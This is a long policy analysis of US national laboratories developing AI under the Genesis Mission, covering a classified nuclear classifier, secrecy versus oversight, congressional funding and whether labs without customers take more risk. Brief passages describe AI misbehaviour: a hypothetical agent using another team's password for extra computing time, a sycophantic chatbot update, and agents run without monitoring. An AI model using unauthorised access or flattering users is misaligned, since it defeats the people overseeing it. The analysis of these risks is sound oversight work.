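The laboratories have a great advantage in testing because their staff know the right answers. The nuclear classifier for Claude shows how they can use this knowledge without revealing it. NNSA staff spent a year trying to get dangerous information out of Claude in a secure setting. They then wrote a list of warning signs at a classification level that let them share it with Anthropic, whose staff used it to build the classifier.

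NNSA had to protect secrets and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations, so neither could show the other its best test material. Instead, Anthropic generated more than 300 artificial conversations, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. NNSA checked the classifier's scores against the correct labels, and Anthropic improved it and repeated the process. In testing, the classifier raised no false alarms and missed about 5% of the harmful conversations, or roughly 11 of 220 if there were 300 conversations in total.

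Real conversations were harder to classify. During a period of tension in the Middle East, the classifier flagged people who were only discussing the news. A second system, which summarises several flagged conversations together, correctly identified these conversations as harmless. The classifier also caught some of Anthropic's own testers, who did not know it was running. This is encouraging, but nobody knows how many harmful conversations there were, so we can't tell how many the classifier missed.

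Outside researchers cannot check much of this. Without the list of warning signs, they cannot judge whether it covers the most dangerous subjects or whether the test was difficult. Anthropic has the list but cannot know what NNSA left out as too secret to share.

Even a test result can reveal a secret. If NNSA told a company which of ten bomb designs from its model would work, the company would learn something it could not learn from the model alone. Twenty truthful yes-or-no answers can identify one possibility among more than a million. For much the same reason, the regulations forbid people with access to Restricted Data from confirming the accuracy of secrets that appear in public. Evaluators may therefore have to limit what they tell a company to an overall verdict, which makes any fault in the model harder to fix.

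### What secrecy protects

A classified network gives a model strong protection against theft. Weights are easy to steal once a thief has access to them. A model with 500 billion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, takes up one terabyte, which a thief could copy in about 13 minutes over a connection of 10 gigabits per second. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* suggests keeping the most valuable weights in data centres built like the secure rooms where officials read classified documents.

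The weapons laboratories already have secure buildings, guards and isolated networks. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) has also set up a cloud computing service for Secret Restricted Data. In *NNSA Demonstrates Swift Action on Genesis Mission* (2025), the agency asked companies how they could help it develop and run AI on classified systems, including "self-improving AI models" for physics and engineering. Such a model would be valuable to a foreign government, and few commercial developers could protect it as well as the laboratories could.

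Isolating a classified network does little against insiders. In the 1990s a Los Alamos scientist copied weapons simulation codes from a classified network to an open one and onto portable tapes. He pleaded guilty in 2000 to one count of mishandling the information, and the government dropped the other 58 charges. Background checks reduce the risk from insiders but cannot remove it. Good security also does not prevent a model from giving an engineer a wrong answer.

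### What secrecy hides

Classification reduces the number of people who might notice an error in a model. Universities and companies can apply for permits to use some kinds of Restricted Data, but the Code of Federal Regulations (*10 CFR 725.6*, 1976) excludes anything about designing, making or using nuclear weapons. An independent evaluator testing a weapons model has to get a clearance and access through the government or one of its contractors, which then has some control over the evaluation.

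Suppose each reviewer has a 10% chance of spotting a particular flaw in a model. Five reviewers working independently would find it 41% of the time, and 50 would find it more than 99% of the time. Real reviewers often overlook the same things, so the actual gain from adding reviewers is smaller. But people from different institutions are more likely to try different tests, and classification excludes most of them.

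Commercial developers keep many failures to themselves, but outsiders can buy access to a released model, look for faults and publish what they find. Nobody without a security clearance can do this with a model on a classified network, and laboratory staff may be unable to publish an account of an incident even if they want to. Other laboratories could then repeat the mistake, particularly those that do only unclassified research.

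In 1997, a commission on government secrecy chaired by Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan described secrecy as a form of regulation, in which officials control what citizens may know through rules that citizens usually cannot see, let alone challenge. The commission accepted that some secrets need strong protection, but argued that the government would protect them better if it had fewer secrets. It wanted Congress to put the principles of classification into law.

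At the Y-12 plant, a legitimate secret hid a danger to the public. In the 1950s and early 1960s, the plant used mercury to separate lithium for hydrogen bombs. An internal report in 1977 estimated that the plant had lost or could not account for about 2.4 million pounds of mercury. Some of it had flowed into a creek that runs through Oak Ridge. The report remained secret until 1983, when the Department released a version in response to a local newspaper's request. Officials had a security reason to hide the quantity of mercury, since it was a clue to how much lithium the plant had made, but that reason was much weaker than the need of people living near the creek to know about it.

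Today's regulations forbid officials from using classification to hide lawbreaking, inefficiency or mistakes, or to avoid embarrassment. They also forbid it for information "bearing solely on" the environment or on public or worker health and safety. The word "solely" excludes much health and safety information from this second rule, including the mercury figures, which also concerned weapons production. If an AI agent gave a technician dangerous instructions for assembling a warhead component, the accident record would probably concern weapon design as well as safety.

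### Reporting a problem from inside

Employees who discover a fault in a classified model can report it to fewer people. They cannot send the evidence to a journalist or post it online, and an ordinary lawyer may not be allowed to read it. They can tell their managers, the Department, its inspector general or a member of Congress, if they do so securely. Legal protection for these reports matters because several people at Sandia told the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board that managers had retaliated against them for raising concerns.

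Contractor employees can complain about retaliation under a Department regulation called Part 708. In May 2026 the Department of Energy (2026) issued a rule under which Part 708 would have expired after one year, and the classification regulations after five, unless the Secretary extended them. The rule exempted the Department's main nuclear safety regulations. The Department argued that expiry dates would force it to review old rules, but critics replied that a rule could lapse because the Department failed to review it in time. The Department withdrew the rule on 9 July, according to Foley & Lardner's *DOE Withdraws Direct Final Rule on Zero-Based Regulating* (2026), but an identical proposal is still pending.

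Contractor employees would keep some protection if Part 708 expired, because other federal laws protect them. If the classification rules expired, the Atomic Energy Act would still make weapons data secret, but the Department's ban on classifying information as Restricted Data to conceal mistakes could disappear.

Current rules encourage employees with access to Restricted Data to challenge its classification, and forbid retaliation against those who do. The agency must reply within 60 days, and the employee can appeal. The procedure can determine only whether a test result should be secret, not whether the model is unsafe or whether anyone must fix it.

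### Inspectors with clearances

Cleared inspectors replace some of the scrutiny lost to classification. The Department's inspector general and the Government Accountability Office can examine classified programmes and publish unclassified versions of their findings. The weapons laboratories also check each other's work, and the long rivalry between Los Alamos and Livermore gives each a reason to look for the other's mistakes.

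The best example of outside review is JASON, a group of academic scientists, many of whom hold clearances. In 2006 it examined the laboratories' research on whether the plutonium in old warheads was deteriorating, and found that the plutonium in most warhead types should last at least 100 years. NNSA released a summary, so the public got a useful answer without the underlying weapons data. A similar group could test a classified AI model and publish its findings. It would need enough computer access to run its own experiments, because a briefing from the developers would cover only the tests they had chosen.

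These arrangements depend heavily on the Department's cooperation. NNSA has refused the Board access to some records, although the law entitles the Board to them. The Board oversees nuclear facilities, so it would have a clear reason to examine an AI model only if the model affected one. The inspector general has a broader mandate but has mostly looked at policies and computer security rather than how models behave.

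Members of Congress can receive classified briefings, and a few committees have staff with the right clearances. But members and staff have many weapons programmes to follow and little time to test a model. They also cannot easily explain a secret problem to voters or ask independent experts about it. The Federal Register version of the Genesis order requires an annual report to the president, but it does not require the Secretary to send the report to Congress or publish it.

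Secrecy can even hide oversight from the people it affects. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia, the defendants in the *Progressive* case could not read one of Warren's opinions because it was classified. Scientists at Argonne wrote to a senator about the case, arguing that the government's own court papers had revealed sensitive information, and the Department classified their letter.

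### Releasing a model for good

Under the Department's open-weight programme, anyone will be able to download Genesis-Science-1, test it and publish its faults, so it should receive far more outside scrutiny than a weapons model. But the Department cannot recall the weights if someone finds a secret in them. An unauthorised release does not automatically declassify Restricted Data, so laboratory staff might have to avoid confirming a secret that anyone with the file could read.

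The risk should be small for most of the training material, since basic science is usually open and other companies' models may already have been trained on much of it. Laboratory material that has never been public is a bigger concern. In December 2025, Congress required the Department to check documents that contain national security information for Restricted Data before releasing them, under the U.S. Code's *Review of certain documents before declassification and release* (2025). But checking documents one at a time does not solve the compilation problem, because a model trained on a thousand files can connect facts across them even if each file is harmless on its own.

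The US Department of Energy screens contributions to its open models through five gates, and a classification check would most likely fall under the one called "rights and handling." A better safeguard against compilation would be to have weapons scientists question the finished model before release, and again after fine-tuning it as an outsider might. They could not prove that no secret remained, but they would be much more likely to find one than reviewers who saw only the training files.

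If the model failed, the Department could remove some of the data and retrain it, or withhold the weights and offer access through a filtered service. The Department probably could not fully explain its decision. Telling contributors which files caused the problem would help them avoid repeating it, but would also point everyone else to those files.

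## How funding by Congress shapes what the laboratories can do

Few members of Congress can examine a classified model, but all of them vote on the laboratories' funding every year. Congress can refuse to fund a project for any reason, including that it looks dangerous. Commercial developers face no such vote, though their investors can refuse to fund a project that looks unprofitable. Congress's power is limited in practice because it votes on large sums and leaves most spending decisions to the Department.

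### How a dollar reaches a laboratory

A federal fiscal year begins on 1 October and takes its number from the year in which it ends, so fiscal year 2027 began in October 2026. Officials start planning about 18 months ahead. If Argonne wants a dollar to run an AI supercomputer, the dollar normally takes this route:

1. Argonne makes its case to the Office of Science. The Department combines the requests from all its offices, the White House budget office revises them, and the president sends the result to Congress.
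2. A subcommittee in each chamber writes an energy and water bill, which sets a total for each account, such as the Office of Science. A report published with the bill divides that total among programmes and gives the Department instructions.
3. The two chambers agree on a single act and the president signs it. A joint explanatory statement replaces the two reports.
4. The White House budget office releases the money in portions, often one for each quarter.
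5. The Department writes a more detailed spending plan, and its programme offices decide which laboratories will do the work.
6. Federal staff add the dollar to Argonne's management and operating contract, and the contractor spends it on salaries, electricity or equipment.

The total in the act is law, but the instructions in the explanatory statement may not be, because energy and water acts only sometimes incorporate the statement, according to the Congressional Research Service. The statement for 2026 did not divide the money among laboratories, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *One Year into the Trump Administration*. A laboratory's budget depends on which of the Department's offices it works for. A senator who votes to fund the Office of Science therefore has little direct say in how much Argonne spends on AI.

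Congress often passes annual spending bills late. It never passed a regular energy and water act for fiscal year 2025 and extended the previous year's funding instead. President Trump signed the 2026 act on 23 January 2026, almost four months into the fiscal year.

### The request for 2027

On 3 April 2026 the White House asked Congress to cut the Office of Science by 13% and fund a new Office of Artificial Intelligence and Quantum. The table shows the main figures from the House Science Committee's *An Overview of the Department of Energy's Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026), a briefing paper for a hearing, and the Congressional Research Service's *Energy and Water Development* (2026). The indented rows are parts of the Office of Science.

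| $ billion | 2026 act | 2027 request | House committee, 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office of Science | 8.25 | 7.14 | 8.53 |
| – Computing research and supercomputers | 1.12 | 1.10 | 1.18 |
| – Basic energy sciences | 2.68 | 2.15 | 2.78 |
| – Biological and environmental research | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Office of AI and Quantum | 0 | 1.20 | 0 |
| NNSA | 25.40 | 32.80 | 27.07 |

The $1.2 billion for the AI office would mainly have supported Lux, Equinox and Solstice, the new AI supercomputers at Oak Ridge and Argonne. Zhang reports that it would have paid for their operation, site upgrades and work on quantum computing. The White House wanted to take the money from unspent funds for hydrogen hubs, regional networks of hydrogen producers and users that Congress funded in a 2021 infrastructure law. The Department cannot spend the hydrogen funds on computers unless Congress changes the purpose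 of those funds.

Congress had just made several such changes in the 2026 act, which redirected $5.16 billion of unspent money from the same infrastructure law, including $150 million to the Office of Science. The Federation of American Scientists reports that both chambers' early drafts also took money from the hydrogen hubs, but the final version did not. Ten weeks after signing the act, the president asked to use hydrogen-hub money for AI.

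Whether the request would have cut science funding depends on which offices one counts. The House Science Committee adds the AI office and some smaller ones to the Office of Science, for a total of $8.38 billion for everything under Darío Gil, the Under Secretary who directs the Genesis Mission. That is $116 million more than in 2026. The committee's paper describes the AI office's $1.2 billion as a reallocation from the Office of Science. The Congressional Research Service and Zhang both trace it to the infrastructure law, which better explains where the money would legally come from. But the committee's description fits the effect, since the Office of Science would have lost $1.11 billion while the AI office gained $1.2 billion.

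Biological and environmental research would have lost more than half its budget. The computing programme would have lost only 1%, though Zhang notes that this included cuts to mathematics and computing research. The weapons laboratories faced much less risk because the White House wanted to increase NNSA's funding by 29%.

### Both chambers refuse the new office

The House Appropriations Committee sent *H.R. 9022* (2026) to the full House on 22 May with no money for the AI office. The committee's vote was 34 to 25 (Kuo, 2026, *House Appropriators Pass the Fiscal Year (FY) 2027 Energy and Water Appropriations*). Representative Andrew Clyde proposed an amendment to cut the Office of Science by $1.4 billion, to roughly the level the president wanted, but it failed.

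The committee's figure for the Office of Science was $8.525 billion. Kuo calls this an increase of $125 million, while the House Science Committee calls it an increase of $275 million. The difference equals the $150 million of infrastructure money that the 2026 act redirected to the office. Kuo appears to include that money in the starting figure.

The House Appropriations Committee refused the office but lists support for the Genesis mission among the ways its bill advances the president's agenda. According to Kuo, the committee also told the Department to keep Genesis projects in line with the original purpose of the programmes that fund them. Under that rule, a fusion programme could easily justify an AI model of hot plasma, but not a general-purpose chatbot. Villafranca (2026) adds in *FY2027 Appropriations Update*, an analysis for the American Geophysical Union, that the committee asked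 for more detail on the mission's costs and infrastructure needs.

The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its draft on 12 November, six weeks after the fiscal year began. *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* (Wilkinson, 2026) reported that the committee also declined to fund the AI office and recommended a ceiling of about $467.8 million for Genesis work across three of the Department's offices. That ceiling is 39% of what the White House wanted for the AI office, but the comparison is rough because the White House wanted its money mainly for particular machines, while the ceiling covers Genesis work more broadly. The Department could also spend less than the ceiling.

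Congress does not close the Department's AI office or stop the Genesis mission by refusing the money. The Department set up the office in late 2025 without waiting for a separate appropriation. In April, Zhang found that the heads of two Office of Science programmes, computing and basic energy sciences, were leading key parts of Genesis. Both programmes have their own budgets.

### Running on last year's budget

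Congress had not agreed on a 2027 funding act by 1 October, so it passed a continuing resolution, a temporary law that funds agencies at about the previous year's level. It expires at midnight on 11 December 2026.

Continuing resolutions normally forbid agencies to start projects that had no funding the year before, though Congress can make exceptions, known as anomalies. This restriction probably matters more to the laboratories' computing programme than being held to last year's budget, because the House bill would raise that budget by only about 5%. Argonne can keep running Aurora on last year's money, but a new machine may have to wait. Managers also tend to put off hiring when they do not know their final budget.

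The decision on Genesis will probably wait until 2027. *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026) quotes Senator Mike Rounds, a member of the Appropriations Committee, as expecting another temporary extension until February or March. The White House reportedly suggested 31 March.

On 7 December the House and Senate still disagreed about how to pass a funding bill. Rosenberg (2026) reported in *Congress Struggles to Finalize a Plan to Avert a Shutdown* that Senate leaders wanted to combine it with the yearly defence policy bill and a farm bill in one large package. House leaders preferred to pass it separately. A dispute over money for military action against Iran, unrelated to the laboratories, made a deal harder.

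If funding lapses, most of the Department's staff may have to stop work before the laboratories do. Contractors can keep spending money already on their contracts, and Office of Science appropriations generally do not expire at the end of the year. A short lapse can therefore leave a laboratory running with fewer Department staff supervising it, as happened at NNSA's nuclear sites in autumn 2025.

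### Moving money and buying machines

After Congress has passed an appropriations act, the Department can still move money between programmes in the same account, which is called reprogramming. Moving money to another account is called a transfer and needs specific legal authority. Recent energy and water acts have required the Department to give the appropriations committees 30 days' notice before changing a programme's budget by more than $5 million or 10%, whichever is less.

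The House committee wants to keep such limits in law for 2027. Kuo reports that the committee's bill would also stop the Department from using reprogramming to start new work. In its report, the committee says the Department should reprogram money only in response to unforeseen events, not "for mere convenience or preference".

Large construction and equipment projects face a second set of controls inside the Department, called critical decisions. Officials first agree on the need (CD-0), then choose an approach and a rough cost range (CD-1). They fix the project's scope, budget and schedule (CD-2), allow construction or major purchases to begin (CD-3), and accept the finished project (CD-4). Congress still provides the money year by year, so a project can pass a step and then wait for funds.

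The funding system suits particle accelerators better than AI supercomputers. An accelerator may be useful for decades, but chip designers release a new generation of chips every year or two, so a supercomputer that takes five years to approve and build may be out of date when it opens. Partnerships with companies, such as the one behind Lux, can be much faster.

Appropriators have reasons to want more control, however. Villafranca reports that the House committee told the Office of Science to assess its major projects because of rising costs and delays. These checks would show whether a computer was late or over budget but not whether a model was dangerous, because a critical decision concerns the machine and not the models scientists later train on it.

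### How the Department departed from directions in 2025

In 2025 the Department moved more than $1 billion away from vehicles, hydrogen, solar, wind and building technologies without a vote by Congress on the change. It gave more to other programmes in the same office, including geothermal energy, water power and the electricity grid. Congress had funded that year with a continuing resolution, and according to the Federation of American Scientists, agencies funded this way had always followed the previous year's instructions.

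It also published its spending plan more than three-quarters of the way through the fiscal year. Members of Congress who objected had less than three months to act, and by then the programmes losing funding had probably already cut back.

This case suggests that Congress has more control over how much the Department spends than over what it spends the money on. The Department changed what its budget paid for, without increasing the total, by ignoring instructions that it evidently did not regard as binding. It could also ignore the Senate's proposed ceiling on Genesis, because the ceiling appears in the explanatory statement. Congress would have to write the ceiling into the act, or make the statement binding, to be confident that the Department would respect it.

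Lawmakers disagree about how much to tighten the rules. Kuo reports that House Democrats proposed language to make the Department release withheld money and reverse the cancellation of $9 billion in projects, but the committee voted it down. The Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* argues that without stronger protections, the administration could still delay or redirect research money. The foundation is an advocacy group that opposes the administration's science cuts, but the events of 2025 support its concern.

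### Does Genesis take money from other research?

By November 2026 there were reports that Gil's office was diverting research funds to Genesis. Gil denied them in an interview with Zhang. Three days later Wilkinson published another interview with Gil, who said that funding limited the mission and that he wanted Congress to provide more.

In its most serious sense, "diverting" would mean that the Department spent money on Genesis that Congress had appropriated for something else, which could break the law. The House committee's direction to respect each programme's original purpose shows that appropriators took this possibility seriously, but it does not show that the Department had diverted money in this way.

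A milder version of the charge is almost certainly true, because some of the money for Genesis would otherwise have gone to different scientists. Much of the early spending came from budgets the Department already had. If the whole $293 million research competition came out of the Office of Science's $8.4 billion for 2026, it would take about 3.5% of that budget.

But the subjects of research may not have changed much. The winning projects include work on fusion, materials and biology, which the same programmes would have funded anyway. A chemist who once applied for money to run experiments may now also have to propose an AI model. This helps science if AI speeds up the work, but it is wasteful if the chemist adds a model only to win the grant. A breakdown of each programme's spending before and after Genesis would show how much money moved, though judging whether it went to better projects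 would take years.

In its 2027 request, the administration proposed cutting the Office of Science by almost as much as it sought for the AI office, which gives critics stronger evidence of what it wants. According to the Senate Appropriations Committee, the White House had asked for a similar cut the year before, and Congress had rejected it. So far, Congress has prevented most of the shift in funding from research to AI that the White House proposed.

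### Pledges and gifts

Public statements about Genesis often mention much larger sums than Congress has considered. They come from different places, and different people can withdraw them.

| Sum | What it is | Who could withdraw it |
|---|---|---|
| $467.8 million | Proposed ceiling on the Department's Genesis work in 2027 | Congress, which has not approved it |
| More than $5 billion | Commitments by about 15 federal agencies | The agencies, or Congress by cutting their budgets |
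| $2.5 billion | Computing, access to models and other help from companies | The companies, within the terms of their agreements |

The agencies plan to take the $5 billion from their own budgets, not from a new appropriation for the laboratories, and to spend much of it on their own research. *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026) reports that the president's science adviser announced the pledge on the same day he acknowledged that overall federal research funding would fall in 2027.

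The National Science Foundation, which pays for much of the basic research at American universities, has joined the Genesis Mission. House appropriators want to cut the foundation's science programmes by 20% and NASA's by 17%, while senators want small increases for both (McKenzie, 2026, *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed*). Congress funds the two agencies through a separate spending bill, so Genesis depends on more than the energy and water act. Asad Ramzanali, a former White House science official, told Tech Policy Press that Genesis should be part of a larger research portfolio and not a substitute for other agencies' work.

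The companies' $2.5 billion is not cash, so its value depends on the prices used to calculate it. If a company counts a service at the $10 it charges customers but spends only $4 to provide it, $2.5 billion in donated services at that ratio costs the companies $1 billion. The Department may still get $2.5 billion worth of use, but only if scientists need what the companies have offered.

Gil says partnerships are important because funding is limited. The mission's consortium of companies, universities and other organisations grew from about 40 members in July to about 70 in November. Relying on partners makes sense for the Department, but it weakens Congress's influence, because donated computing needs no yearly vote and a company that provides it can decide which models to offer and when to replace them. If appropriators keep refusing money for the Department's own machines, they will push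 the laboratories to rely more on computing that Congress controls less.

### The effect on risk

Yearly funding votes could make the laboratories safer AI developers, partly because the Department has to explain its plans, often in public, to people who did not make them. Energy Secretary Chris Wright was due to answer questions on the 2027 request before the House Science Committee in June 2026, and Gil has given committees demonstrations and technical help. Committees can ask what a project costs, who runs it and what it has achieved, which are questions a private company can usually refuse to answer.

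Congress could also attach safety conditions to the money, such as forbidding the Department to release a model's weights until independent scientists have tested the model for dangerous biological abilities. The House directions that Kuo and Villafranca describe concern costs, infrastructure and the purpose of the money instead. Gil told Axios (*Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push*, 2026) that he wants a bipartisan law to make Genesis permanent. Such a law would be a natural place for safety requirements, as the failed FASST bill showed, but it would not provide any money.

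The White House budget office has to publish how it releases money to agencies, but the administration has tried to take down the website where it does so. Kuo reports that Democratic appropriators have supported a lawsuit to keep the site up. Without this information, Congress might not find out that the administration was holding back money for safety work until the year was nearly over.

Annual funding can also encourage risk-taking. A programme that has to defend its budget every spring needs results that politicians can understand. A new material or a robot at work makes a better demonstration than months of testing that find nothing wrong, and testing that finds a serious flaw may give opponents a reason to cut the programme. Gil told Wilkinson that the mission was "showing that we're executing well". Any official seeking money has to show this. Programmes are therefore under pressure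 to launch things before the next budget, even when safety staff want more time.

Politicians also want benefits for the places they represent. The Department of Energy advertised that applications to its Genesis competition came from all 50 states. Chuck Fleischmann, who chairs the House subcommittee on energy and water, represents the Tennessee district that includes Oak Ridge. He has called the Office of Science one of his highest priorities. Villafranca notes that the bill from Fleischmann's committee would set aside $35 million for a programme that helps states with little federal research funding.

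Members of Congress cannot earmark the Department's money for local projects in 2027. The Congressional Research Service reports that both chambers accept energy and water earmarks only for the Army Corps of Engineers and the Bureau of Reclamation, which manage dams and waterways. Members therefore have to influence the laboratories through programme budgets and informal pressure.

Spreading the work has mixed effects on safety. It makes a frontier training run less likely, because such a run needs a lot of money in one place. But it also puts AI agents in many more laboratories and universities, each of which needs people who know how to supervise them. And once a project employs people in many districts, members of Congress are less likely to stop it if it turns out to be dangerous.

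Proposed cuts may harm the laboratories even when Congress rejects them. Under the White House's proposals for 2026, the laboratories would reportedly have laid off 3,000 or more people, and the National Laboratory of the Rockies would have lost 72% of its budget. Congress passed much milder cuts, but some experienced staff may not want to face the threat of layoffs every year. Companies would be glad to hire those who understand AI, whom the laboratories need to test models.

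The biggest limitation of the yearly vote is that Congress looks at how much a project costs rather than how dangerous it is. Appropriators notice a $1.2 billion office but are unlikely to notice a team that spends $500,000 fine-tuning an open-weight model on pathogen data, although that model could be much more dangerous than a large weather model. Congress can therefore stop the laboratories from building an enormous computer, but it is poorly placed to stop a small, risky experiment on one they already have.

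### Compared with commercial spending

Large technology companies spend far more. In early 2026, Amazon forecast about $200 billion of capital spending for the year, Google's parent Alphabet $175 billion to $185 billion, and Meta $115 billion to $135 billion. At the midpoints of those ranges, the three would spend about $505 billion, or $1.4 billion a day. The Senate's proposed ceiling for a year of Genesis work equals about eight hours of that spending, the $1.2 billion that Congress refused equals less than a day, and the entire 2026 Office of Science budget equals about six days.

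These comparisons exaggerate the gap in AI research. Amazon also builds warehouses, and all three companies use many of their computers to serve customers rather than to train models. Funding at the Senate's ceiling could in principle pay for four training runs of 10²⁶ operations on rented chips, at roughly $100 million per run.

The amount Congress provides therefore does not rule out one large training run. The House committee's direction is a more immediate obstacle because it ties Genesis money to the purposes of existing science programmes, few of which have a reason to pay for a general-purpose model. To keep up with commercial developers, the Department would also have to ask Congress for more money every year.

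## Whether developers without paying customers take more risk

Commercial developers may be more careful than the laboratories because they get much of their money from customers, who stop paying for a model that invents facts, deletes files or ignores instructions. To keep those customers, companies work on alignment, which means getting a model to do reliably what its developers and users intend. A laboratory that trains a model for its own scientists loses no sales when the model misbehaves. On this argument, it will put less effort into alignment, so its models will behave worse.

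### What customers notice

Customers do punish faults they can see. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT within days because users complained that it flattered them and endorsed bad ideas. But customers had also helped cause the problem, because OpenAI had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people tend to reward answers that agree with them. Some of the company's testers had felt that the update was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because trial users liked it.

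People also judge models poorly outside their own field. In *Aligned to whom?*, Lopopolo (2026) writes that his experience as a software engineer lets him see bad habits in the code that models write. He suspects their accounting and legal work has similar faults that he could not spot. He blames training in which non-experts rewarded work that an expert would have rejected.

Rare faults are even harder to notice. Suppose a model does something disastrous once in 10 million tasks. A business that gives it 10,000 tasks a month would see this about once every 83 years, on average. A developer whose customers run 100 million tasks a day could find about ten cases a day if its monitoring were good enough. At Livermore, where nearly 10,000 people have access to Claude, the fault would appear about once every 50 days if each person ran 20 tasks a day. A company with many customers may therefore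 benefit more from the evidence they generate than from their threat to leave.

Customers have little reason to complain when a model harms other people. For example, a person who wants instructions for making a poison will be satisfied with a model that provides them.

### Whether commercial pressure produces alignment

Companies need their models to behave well enough to sell. *Stop boycotting alignment roles!* (Halberstadt, 2026) describes some AI safety researchers' worry that alignment work speeds companies up because they cannot deploy a model without it. If they are right, customers do pay for some alignment. But in *Why I support prosaic alignment* (2026), Halberstadt expects that when companies cannot solve a problem, too much money will depend on the release, so they will use "cheap tricks that appear to work" and then fail badly in unfamiliar situations.

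A model can satisfy nearly every customer and still be dangerous. In *Does most AI x-risk come from mostly-aligned models?* (RohanS, 2026), Rohan Subramani estimates about a 90% chance that current models do roughly what developers and users intend on the vast majority of inputs. If they do, he gives an 80% chance that this will remain true up to the first superintelligent systems. He still thinks the few exceptions could leave a risk of catastrophe above 10%. Owen Cotton-Barratt, another participant in the discussion, thought instead that most of the danger came from models that consistently pursue large unintended goals, which customers might also not notice.

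Researchers inside the companies have similar worries. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, adapted from a document for Anthropic's staff, evhub (2025) calls most current language models "pretty well aligned" but expects later ones to be much harder to align.

Companies' published test results also suggest that customers ask about capability more than safety. The essay *the perilous state of frontier ai* cites Stanford's 2026 AI Index, which found that leading companies consistently report results for capability tests but report none for most safety tests. This is only indirect evidence, since large customers may ask for safety results in private, and companies may distrust the public tests.

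Some safety work costs a company sales. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made this point in a reply to Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate who had criticised the company (reproduced in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*). Amodei's examples include aggressive filtering of biology questions, the delay of the company's Mythos model, and its clash with the Defense Department. He has an interest in presenting these decisions as sacrifices, and Mowshowitz thinks that other considerations left the company little choice in several cases. Even so, customers are unlikely to have demanded a biology filter that also blocks some harmless questions. Convictions, fear of regulation and concern for reputation must explain part of what companies do, and a laboratory can have all of these motives without selling anything.

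### Scientists as users

The laboratories have no paying customers for their models, but a model that often gets facts wrong will soon lose its users. Scientists can refuse to use it, and they are better than most people at checking answers. A chemist can compare a predicted melting point with a measurement, and a physicist can rerun a calculation with a trusted program.

Scientists are less likely to check how the model got its answer. An agent might find a promising alloy by using another team's password to get extra computing time. A metallurgist who sees that the prediction is correct may never read the log. A commercial customer might miss this too, but a company with a large agent business has a stronger reason to look for it, because one such incident could frighten many customers.

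This question hardly matters for the narrow scientific models that laboratories mostly train from scratch. A weather model has no access to passwords and takes no actions, so its users need little from it beyond accuracy.

The commercial models that laboratory staff use for general work have whatever alignment the companies' customers have paid for. Fine-tuning can undo part of it. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues found that further training on harmless data could make a language model more likely to answer dangerous requests. A laboratory that fine-tunes a model for nuclear physics therefore has to repeat the safety tests, and it has no customers who would complain if it didn't.

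The argument about customers is therefore strongest for a general-purpose agent that a laboratory has trained or heavily tuned for a small group of scientists, as the Genesis Mission plans to do. Nobody appears to have compared how laboratories' agents and companies' agents behave, so the claim that the laboratories' agents will behave worse is still a prediction.

### Caution without a sales deadline

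Having no customers could also make a laboratory safer, because it loses little by testing a model for another month. It earns nothing from a launch and has no market share to lose to a rival, whereas a company that waits may permanently lose customers.

Commercial competition affects even companies that say they want to go slower. Amodei published an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier" in September 2026, and two months later ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as the year before. Amodei argues that a company has far more influence over the industry's standards if it is at the frontier. That may be true, but this reasoning also gives a cautious company a permanent reason to keep up.

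The Department's leaders also say they are in a race. The order that created the Genesis Mission opens with the claim that America is racing for global dominance in AI, and Energy Secretary Chris Wright has called AI the next Manhattan Project. Gil gave his *Testimony of Dr. Darío Gil, Under Secretary for Science* (2025) at a hearing on "Prioritizing American Science and Technology Leadership". According to Axios, he wants the government to shape new technologies before a crisis occurs or a competitor such as China gains an advantage. Competition with China gives the Department a reason to hurry, even though preventing a crisis is a cautious aim.

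A race against a country may be harder to leave than a race against a company. A company can see what its rivals have released, but officials have to guess at the progress of a secret foreign programme and can always assume it is ahead. The Manhattan Project began as a race against Germany. By the end of 1944 the physicist Joseph Rotblat had learned that the Germans were not building a bomb, and he left Los Alamos. Hardly anyone followed him, and the work continued after Germany surrendered.

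Official speeches are still weak evidence of how a laboratory behaves day to day. A computer scientist at Argonne may never feel pressure to compete with China. But the people who give the speeches would probably decide whether to release a model or delay a demonstration. The lack of sales makes it easier for them to be cautious but gives them no reason to be.

### What companies promise

Commercial developers have written more about the risks of their models than the laboratories have. Their main documents are safety frameworks, which describe the dangerous abilities a company tests for and how it will respond if it finds them. California made these frameworks compulsory for the largest developers in 2026.

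The promises have become more flexible. Calvin complains that the third version of Anthropic's policy dropped the company's commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it could not show that the risk was acceptable. Calvin also says that Anthropic wrote a weaker "frontier compliance framework" with no binding rules on how the company uses models internally. Amodei defends both changes as necessary for flexibility. California law may have encouraged the compliance framework, because the state can fine a company for breaking its own framework, so a company that promises less in it has less to be fined for.

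Anthropic still discloses a lot. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers the company's monitoring of internal use, its review before staff can use a new model, and the ways its own argument could be wrong. The report also covers unreleased models. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists some of the lapses the company admits, such as agents that ran without monitoring or restrictions with access to sensitive resources.

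*How we measure alignment* (OpenAI, 2026) explains how OpenAI gives models fixed sets of tests, monitors their behaviour during training and use, and has auditors try to provoke bad behaviour. It also describes where each method falls short.

On 29 September, six companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the accord has four layers of oversight, including outside audits, and that the White House was considering whether to make it binding. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The accord is between the White House and companies, so it adds no duties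 for the laboratories.

### Outside review at Anthropic

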